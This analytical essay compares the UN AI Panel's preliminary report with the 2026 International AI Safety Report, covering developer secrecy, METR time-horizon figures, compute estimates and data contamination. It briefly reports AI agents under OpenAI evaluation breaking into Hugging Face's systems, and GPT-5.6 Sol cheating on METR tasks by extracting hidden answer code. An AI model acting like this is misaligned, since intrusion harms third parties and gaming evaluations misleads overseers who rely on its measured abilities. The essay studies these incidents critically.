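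Other parts of the report rely more on company evidence. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam come from Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. A box on cyberattacks draws heavily on Anthropic's account of its own model, Mythos, and presents the company's results as established facts. The Panel does not mark industry-affiliated references, as the 2026 Report does with an asterisk, so readers must search a list of 386 sources to find out who produced a claim.

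### Confidence and dissent

The UN Panel describes its task as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". It does this well in economics, where it reports estimates of AI's effect on productivity that differ by a factor of ten. It also cites both a study that found falling employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. But it reports no disagreement about capabilities, even though the 2026 Report had found little consensus on how fast AI would progress.

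The disclaimer says that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. The report doesn't state which points members disputed or how many members objected. The Panel also has no fixed scale of confidence. It uses "may", "likely" and "potentially" in their everyday senses, and many of its bullet points have no qualification.

Publicity for the report left out some of its qualifications. The Panel wrote that agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the present rate of improvement continued. UN News' *'The science is here'* omitted that condition when it listed the Panel's warnings. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, described some of the findings as "independently verified". The Panel had collected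 and weighed other people's research but had not repeated any of it.

### Developers' data and the power to ask for it

The Panel lists information asymmetry first among the reasons AI is hard to assess. It says that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment, but assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel cites only the 2026 Report for this passage.

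The report also describes how researchers can train a second program to read a model's internal activity and predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can test this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity, which published documents can't replace. To assess economic effects, the Panel thinks national statistical offices will need more access to developers' data.

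The Panel doesn't connect the missing information to its own findings. It reports the rise in benchmark scores on one page and warns on the next that models can memorise published answers, but it never says how much of the rise might come from memorisation, or that developers are best placed to check. Its closing list of evidence gaps has seven entries, from labour markets to the environment, and none is about developers' unpublished results. Under biological and chemical misuse, it says that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". It doesn't say how much companies' unpublished tests could add to that understanding.

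The Panel has no power to request such data. The UN General Assembly allowed it to form working groups and consult experts informally. It also encouraged the private sector to support the Panel, but mentioned only voluntary contributions and travel support. No company or government has a duty to answer the Panel's questions. General Assembly resolutions don't bind private companies, so a legal right to data was never likely. But the Assembly could have asked governments to help the Panel obtain data, or set up a way for companies to submit results in confidence, and it did neither.

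Having members who work for technology companies doesn't solve this problem. Barral may well know unpublished results from Google DeepMind, but she presumably must keep them confidential, and the Panel could not cite them anyway.

### The two assessments compared

| | 2026 Report | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | British government, after the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
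| Subject | Emerging risks at the frontier | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Writing team of 34 under one chair | 40 appointed members with two co-chairs |
| Role of governments | Nominees commented on a draft, without a veto | Voted on the members, with no approval of the text |
| Outside review | Specialists, companies and civil society | None described |
| Evidence cut-off | December 2025 | None stated |
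| Company sources | Marked with an asterisk | Unmarked |

The 2026 Report is the better source on frontier capabilities, despite its older figures. It explains more of its reasoning, reports disputes and shows which sources have a commercial interest. The UN Panel's strength is its breadth. It covers languages, schools, farming and children's rights, and its members come from countries that have little say in how companies develop AI.

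The Panel also comes closer to giving advice. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the UN would be a promising host for talks between developers and governments. All three are policy judgements, and the last favours the UN, which set up the Panel.

Having Bengio in charge of both has practical advantages. The two reports use similar definitions of general-purpose AI and describe the same evidence dilemma, so officials can read them together without reconciling different terms. The Panel also had only four months and would have wasted much of that time by starting from nothing, but its co-chair already knew a recent assessment that over 100 experts had helped write or check.

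Agreement between the UN Panel's report and the 2026 Report is weaker evidence than it appears. The UN Panel cites the 2026 Report at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma and the gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Both reports also take their main capability charts from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI made a mistake or Bengio misjudged something, the UN Panel's report is likely to repeat the error rather than expose it.

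Bengio does not control the Panel, however. He co-chairs it with Ressa, and the other 38 members include specialists in fields far from his own. One report describes four scenarios for the future and the other a single path, which suggests that he did not simply carry over his earlier conclusions. It seems fair to treat the reports as separate opinions on economics or education, where the Panel did its own reading, but as closer to a single opinion on developers' secrecy and the pace of progress.

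### The September brief and the plan for 2027

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

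The brief appeared about ten weeks after the breach, which is very fast for an international assessment. OpenAI and METR had both published reports on the incident in late August, and outsiders could presumably study it in such detail only because OpenAI released records or let METR see them. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version".

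The tone of the press release is also stronger than the caution it describes. It says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". On the same day, several members warned against apocalyptic language about AI. According to The Straits Times, Bengio told reporters that people should separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. The annual report would be more useful if it made this distinction in each chapter.

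The Panel plans further briefs, which may cover subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Its first comprehensive report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. That gives the members about ten months after the preliminary report, enough for a proper outside review if they start early. The General Assembly may then reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during a review of UN digital policy at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Governments that want the Panel to see developers' unpublished results could propose a procedure for this during the review.

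## How quickly a reported figure goes out of date: the length of tasks AI can complete

The 2026 Report describes the progress of AI agents partly by the length of the software tasks they can finish, using dated results published by METR. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Because the chart and the report are both public, anyone can work out how old the figure was when governments first read it. Developers' secrecy matters less here than elsewhere, since METR could test the models and the assessors could read its results. The figure went out of date mainly because models improved and METR changed its tests.

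### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A model's horizon is how long skilled people typically need for tasks the model completes with 50% success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

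METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task, with software that lets the model use tools. A program scores the attempts, and human reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success at each human completion time:

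P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 0.8, which equals h × 4^(−1/β).

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (forum user tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

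A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and always failed about a third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest, so retrying a failed task often wouldn't have helped.

The tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, with clearer criteria for success, and METR times people who are new to the project, much like a new employee. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do what an experienced professional does in a day.

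### The model behind the report's figure

Bengio and colleagues write that the most capable systems achieve 50% success on software tasks lasting "just over two hours", and 80% only on 25-minute tasks. They don't name a model, but both numbers match METR's original results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Elsewhere they give the task length for 80% success as 30 minutes, which may be rounded or come from a slightly later model.

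In November, before the report's December cut-off, METR published a higher estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The report left this estimate out, but that did little harm because GPT-5's value is well within the range.

The nine weeks between the cut-off and publication mattered more. On 19 December METR added an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. This was about twice the figure for GPT-5. On 29 January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. When the report appeared five days later, "just over two hours" was no longer METR's estimate even for GPT-5.

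The report's figure for the rate of progress was also out of date. Bengio and colleagues say the 80% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months for six years. METR's 50% horizon has doubled at about the same average rate, every 196.5 days since 2019, but it has grown much faster recently. In its January update, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on the old tasks and 88.6 days on the new ones.

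The choice of period greatly affects the report's forecast that AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, if the trend continues. From 25 minutes in August 2025, the 80% horizon would reach about five and a half hours two years later if it doubled every 196.5 days, and about 126 hours, or three working weeks, if it doubled every 88.6 days. Both estimates assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR describes the two trends as very similar.

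### Calculating the lag

If a capability doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lag of L days. GPT-5 came out 180 days before the 2026 Report. The table shows the growth factor for each of METR's three doubling times, at that lag and at two longer ones.

| Time since GPT-5's release | Doubling every 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | Every 130.8 days (since 2023) | Every 88.6 days (since 2024) |
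|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days: the report appears | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 274 days: METR adds Claude Mythos Preview | 2.6 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 545 days: a year after publication | 6.8 | 18 | 71 |

On these trends, the length of tasks that frontier AI could complete was already two to four times the printed figure on the day governments received it. The bottom row matters for an annual series because officials may still be quoting one edition just before the next appears.

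Only 64 of the 180 days fell between the cut-off and publication. Publishing on the day of the cut-off would have reduced the error by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. During the other 116 days, GPT-5 and models close to it were still the best that METR had measured.

### What METR measured afterwards

| Model | METR added it | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
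| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | none | at least 16 hours |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two days after the report came out, and METR added it to the chart on 20 February. Its horizon of about 12 hours is more than five times the report's figure of "just over two hours". But the new tasks had already raised GPT-5's score by a factor of 1.6, so comparing the two published numbers overstates how much the models had improved.

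On the expanded tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.4 times GPT-5's. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5's 214 minutes predates METR's 3 March correction of a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. If GPT-5's value fell by the full 20%, the ratio would be about 4.2. These ratios imply that the horizon doubled every 88 to 104 days between the two models, close to the fastest trend in the table above.

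The result for Opus 4.5 is less clear. It came out 109 days after GPT-5, and its horizon on the expanded tasks is only 1.5 times as long, which fits the slow trend since 2019. On the original tasks the ratio is 2.1, which fits the faster trend. METR's uncertainty ranges on the expanded tasks overlap heavily (117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5), so neither ratio is strong evidence, and a trend through many models is more reliable than a comparison of two.

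The trend also depends on which tasks are used. For the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

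By then METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could complete almost everything in it. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A METR employee calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had come close to that, or passed it, by May.

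### Why newer data may not settle the figure

An assessor who wanted a fresh number in the summer of 2026 could have turned to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

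| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Across scoring rules, the highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 88.6 days, the frontier would take more than 13 months to advance that far, so the choice of rule changes the figure more than the report's six-month lag does. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol looks no better than Opus 4.6, a model from February, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out.

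None of the three values is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do it, but it might have succeeded without the shortcut. Discarding these attempts removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. OpenAI may hold other evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it isn't withholding the score the model would have achieved on METR's tasks without cheating, because nobody knows that score.

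METR considered none of the numbers robust but still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. An international panel that cited this evaluation would therefore be relying partly on the developer, even though an independent body ran the tests.

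### Problems with the measure itself

The human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its expanded set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis deserves some caution because it is a forum post by a pseudonymous author who says AI wrote nearly all the code. If the result holds, the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, and a panel would do better to emphasise the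 trend.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since GPT-4, which had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, came from progress through this easier range. The lag formula still converts days into multiples of task length, but equal multiples don't represent equal gains in ability.

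The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work may matter more to a government than either of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, months after METR had credited public models with horizons of 12 hours or more. For real research work, the 2026 Report's figure of "just over two hours" was roughly right in October 2026, more than a year after GPT-5's release.

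This agreement is partly luck, since Bengio and colleagues were reporting a benchmark. But they also warned that METR's tasks are less messy than real software projects and may overstate progress, and that warning has held up better than the number. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's data that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. He is right that they overestimate current ability, at least for OpenAI's research tasks. His case against rapid progress is weaker, because the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Outsiders can't check these figures, and the average hides large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code to run models for users.

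METR has since tried to measure more than tidy software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents a new set of evaluations. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and one of the 2026 Report's writers, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

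The pace may also have changed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The scores come from Anthropic's version of a general capability index, so the result doesn't translate directly into time horizons. But if growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time measured before October 2025 would be almost twice as long as the current one. Most of the acceleration came from unreleased models, which a chart of public models could not have included.

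### A forecast that lasted five months

Forecasts can go out of date too. In the 2026 Report, the experts' median forecasts for FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems were 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In July 2026, the UN Panel reported a score of 88% on the first three tiers. The undergraduate-level problems are the easiest in the set, so the score on them alone was presumably at least as high. AI had therefore passed the 2030 forecast about four years early, less than five months after the report published it.

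A median forecast allows a 50% chance that the event will come sooner, so one early result doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. Still, few of them can have thought a result of 88% was likely by mid-2026 if their median for 2030 was 75%. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because the UN Panel didn't say how much computing power its unnamed model used.

Faster publication would have helped less with this forecast than with the time horizon, because even a report published the day after the survey would have contained the same forecast. The report could instead have included the range of the experts' forecasts, or how accurate the same group's earlier forecasts had been.

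### Late notes and Key Updates

The same problem affected the January 2025 edition on a smaller scale. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, a model with much higher scores on difficult tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio left the main text unchanged and added a chair's note. He wrote that the new results suggested AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but that there was no public information yet on how o3 performed in the real world.

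The note relied on results that OpenAI had shared for a model that outsiders could not yet use freely. METR added o3 to its chart on 16 April 2025, 11 weeks after the edition appeared. On the original tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had added 12 days earlier. Bengio was right to think o3 was a substantial advance, and waiting for METR would have left governments uninformed for those 11 weeks. The note was also easy to interpret because he said where the results came from and what was missing.

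The October 2025 Key Update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. By mid-October, GPT-5 had been out for about ten weeks. On METR's trends, a figure for GPT-5 published then would have been too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, compared with 1.9 to 4.1 if published in February. But both updates came out before the second edition, and Opus 4.6 was released two days after it. An update would have to follow a main edition within weeks to correct this kind of error, and even the UN Panel's quick brief on loss of control took about ten weeks.

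Readers can also consult METR's chart directly, but it is incomplete. METR needs at least one or two weeks for each evaluation and leaves out some important models. In the summer of 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### What review adds

Faster updates would not have prevented every error. METR's value for Opus 4.6 was public for 11 days before METR corrected its statistical mistake, so a panel that rushed out an update in late February would probably have printed a number that METR soon lowered. In June, a hurried panel could have chosen 11 hours or 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the three values. Reviewers with a few weeks could at least have insisted that the panel print all three and explain why they differ.

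Review is most useful for the text that explains a number. The 2026 Report warns that an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses, and that tidy benchmark tasks exaggerate practical ability. These warnings took judgement and did not depend on which model was ahead that month, so they can safely go through several rounds of comment. A table of current scores goes out of date sooner. It doesn't need the same review, because a small team could update it from public results with known dates while reviewers read the main text.

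Even without an update, Bengio and colleagues could have made the figure much easier to use by naming GPT-5, its release date and METR's original task set in the sentence that gave it. An official reading the report in May 2026 could then have found GPT-5 on METR's chart, seen its revised value and compared it with newer models on the same tasks.

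## Training compute and training data: estimating what companies do not publish

METR can measure a released model's time horizon by giving it tasks, but no test shows exactly how much compute was used to train it. The developer knows the figure but usually doesn't publish it. Assessors want it because larger training runs have driven much of the progress in AI, and because many forecasts extend the trend in compute. The 2026 Report takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, which estimates the missing ones from public information.

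### Two formulas

Researchers count compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications on a chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's database of models, describes two main methods for models whose developers publish no total. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is usually 30 to 50% in large training runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI disclosed that an image model took about 2,500 chip-days to train on a known type of chip. Epoch AI assumed a number format and a utilisation of 30%, and estimated that the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

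The second method starts from the model and its data:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six therefore gives an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs, because it does not require guessing how much of the hardware's capacity was used.

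Both methods are easy to use when developers publish the necessary details. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave enough information to calculate that training took about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

### GPT-4 by both methods

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing any of these inputs. Figures for most of them leaked later that year, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

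| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 Nvidia A100s | Leaked; other public guesses go as low as 10,000 |
| Peak speed | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | Manufacturer's specification |
| Utilisation | 35% | Assumption within the usual range |
| Training time | 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds | Middle of an outside estimate |
| Parameters active for each token | 280 billion | Leaked |
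| Training tokens | 13 trillion | Leaked |

The training time comes from *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis that puts it at 90 to 100 days. Multiplying the first four rows gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The second formula, 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, also gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4 at "likely around" 2 × 10²⁵.

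These three results agree closely, but they don't confirm each other. The leaked figures circulated together, so their agreement mainly shows that they are consistent, and invented figures could be consistent too. Epoch AI's estimate isn't an independent check either, because it rests on second-hand reports of GPT-4's hardware and training time.

Both formulas are simple products, so if one input is wrong by a factor of two, the result is too.

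| Change to the inputs | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Half as many chips | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Twice as many tokens | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Half as many chips and half the training time | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 chips instead of 25,000 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| All 1.8 trillion leaked parameters instead of the active 280 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The last row shows why the formula needs the number of parameters a model uses for each token rather than its full parameter count. According to the leak, GPT-4 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so using the full count would overestimate the compute more than sixfold.

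Independent errors partly cancel out. If each of the four hardware inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 16 at worst, but typically by a factor of about four (2 to the power of √4). The size of the error also matters legally, because the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. GPT-4's estimated training compute is only about twice that threshold.

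Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three classes. It is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of its estimate for the best-documented models, a factor of 10 for the middle class and a factor of 31 for the most speculative. Its example of the most speculative class is GPT-4, which implies a 90% range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that model.

OpenAI's reported spending suggests that the top of this range is too high. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, a forum post, cites leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. Leaked figures for the number of chips and the training time imply 57 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, the run cost $57 million, and even $400 million would have bought only about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's bands reflect the quality of a class of evidence,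 so a reader with other evidence can sometimes narrow them for a particular model.

### When only test scores are available

When outsiders have neither hardware figures nor parameter counts for a closed model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the closed model's score. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and labels the figure "low-precision".

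Researchers can't learn how compute affects capability from compute estimates that already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude such estimates from studies of that relationship. An international panel testing whether larger training runs still produce better models would have to exclude them too.

The method also fails when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 does better on many benchmarks. An estimate from test scores would probably have ranked the two models' compute the wrong way round. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found gains in post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training, and that competition made it unwilling to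 take the extra time to scale this up.

GPT-5 also broke the trend in training compute. OpenAI released it about five months after GPT-4.5, so if compute grew fivefold a year, GPT-5 would have used about twice as much as GPT-4.5. It apparently used less, which shows that a trend across many models is a poor guide to the next one. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The compute used in a final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much a company uses overall.

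Outsiders can use data-centre capacity to estimate an upper limit on the training compute of the closed models of 2026. In December 2025, Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time it took to train GPT-4, or about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in total. He expected the largest site to be able to do more than twice as much by the end of 2026. But a company may train a model on a small part of a site or across several sites, so this limit can't show whether Epoch AI was right to predict that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

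### How much uncertainty reaches the 2026 Report

Bengio and colleagues write that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. They say that if this continued until 2030, such models could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today. In the key points at the start of the same section, however, they give a 125-fold increase by 2030. They don't explain the difference, but fivefold annual growth would produce a 3,125-fold increase over five years (5⁵) and a 125-fold increase over three (5³).

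The difference affects whether the growth is feasible. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, which Bengio and colleagues say the largest runs have "likely" exceeded, a 125-fold increase gives about 10²⁸ and a 3,000-fold increase gives 3 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI estimated that a data-centre campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹, so the smaller increase would need a campus at the bottom of that range and the larger would need one at the top.

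The growth rate is also less certain than it looks. One of its two Epoch AI sources has "4–5x per year" in its title, and fourfold growth for five years gives an increase of about 1,000 times, a third of the printed figure. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues say frontier training runs cost approximately $500 million in computing alone, but one of the two sources they cite is an analysis of a single model, xAI's Grok 4.

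The 2026 Report conveys some of the uncertainty by using "likely" in its sentences on 10²⁶ operations and on GPT-5, and by giving a range for improvements in algorithms. But it leaves out Epoch AI's error bands, which matter most to a reader because "likely" can't convey how uncertain each estimate is. Even for models from the same company, Epoch AI's range spans a factor of five for GPT-4o (1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations) and a factor of 100 for the video generator Sora Turbo (10²⁴ to 10²⁶).

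The growth trend is more reliable than the figures for individual models. If every estimate were double the true value, the estimated growth rate would still be correct. It would be wrong only if the errors grew or shrank over time. That could happen as companies publish less and estimators rely more on test scores, so an assessment should include the share of its recent data points that comes from disclosed figures.

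### Why training data is harder

Outsiders can put limits on a model's training compute, a single number, by looking at the supply of chips, electricity and money. No physical limit shows whether a particular document is among the perhaps billions in the training data. An outsider who knew a model's compute and parameter count could work out the number of training tokens from the second formula, but not what they contained.

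The contents matter for capability claims mainly because of data contamination. Suppose a model has seen a share c of a benchmark's questions in training and recalls all their answers, and would answer a share p of unseen questions correctly. Its score s is then:

s = c + (1 − c) × p

If a model correctly answers every test question that was in its training data, a score of 80% overstates its success rate on new questions. That rate is 75% if a fifth of the test questions were in the training data, and 60% if half were. Contamination can also reverse a ranking. A model that scores 84% with 30% of the questions in its training data has a success rate of 77% on new questions, which is worse than a model that scores 80% with none in its training data. Real models don't recall everything in their training data, so these examples show the largest possible effect for a given overlap.

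Outsiders can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. A large drop suggests that the model had memorised answers, although the new questions may be harder. Keeping questions private also helps, but only until someone runs them on a closed model through the developer's own service, because the developer then receives the questions. A developer can search its training data directly, which takes less effort and is more conclusive.

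Contamination makes old public benchmarks weak evidence of progress. Researchers published GPQA in 2023, so its questions have had years to spread across the internet. When a panel reports a rise from 80% to 95%, some of the gain may come from newer models having trained on more of the test questions. Results on newly written problems, such as those in each year's Mathematical Olympiad, are less affected.

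### Scoring companies on disclosure

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was the first attempt to measure how much each developer publishes. It scored ten companies on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. The average score was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports. The companies released new information that year on an average of 16.6 questions each.

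Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for the 2025 edition. Twelve now cover how a company acquires data, three cover how it processes the data, five cover the data's properties and nine cover compute. Others cover the model, its release and its effects. The average score fell back to 40.69. The 13 companies form three groups: IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78; seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, average 36; and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15.

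The addition of new companies can't account for the whole 17-point fall in the overall average. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six each. Those six lost 15.5 points on average, close to the overall fall. But the researchers picked out these six because their scores fell, and the indicators had changed for all of them. There is good evidence that Meta and Mistral became much more secretive, but losses of two to six points could easily come from the changed indicators.

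Companies that publish models for anyone to download may not be open about how they made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish such models, yet their average transparency score is 30.

A total score has weaknesses. Each indicator counts for one point, so a company gains as much from disclosing a reward scheme for reporting flaws as from disclosing something that would change how experts read its test results. The index also rewards disclosures without checking that they are true. A company that withholds a hazardous detail loses the same point as one that hides something embarrassing. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports and engage with the researchers, which means that part of the score measures effort.

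The index is still useful to assessment writers if they look at individual indicators rather than the total. They should also mention that they are not entirely independent of it, because three of its authors, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Nestor Maslej, also helped write the 2026 Report.

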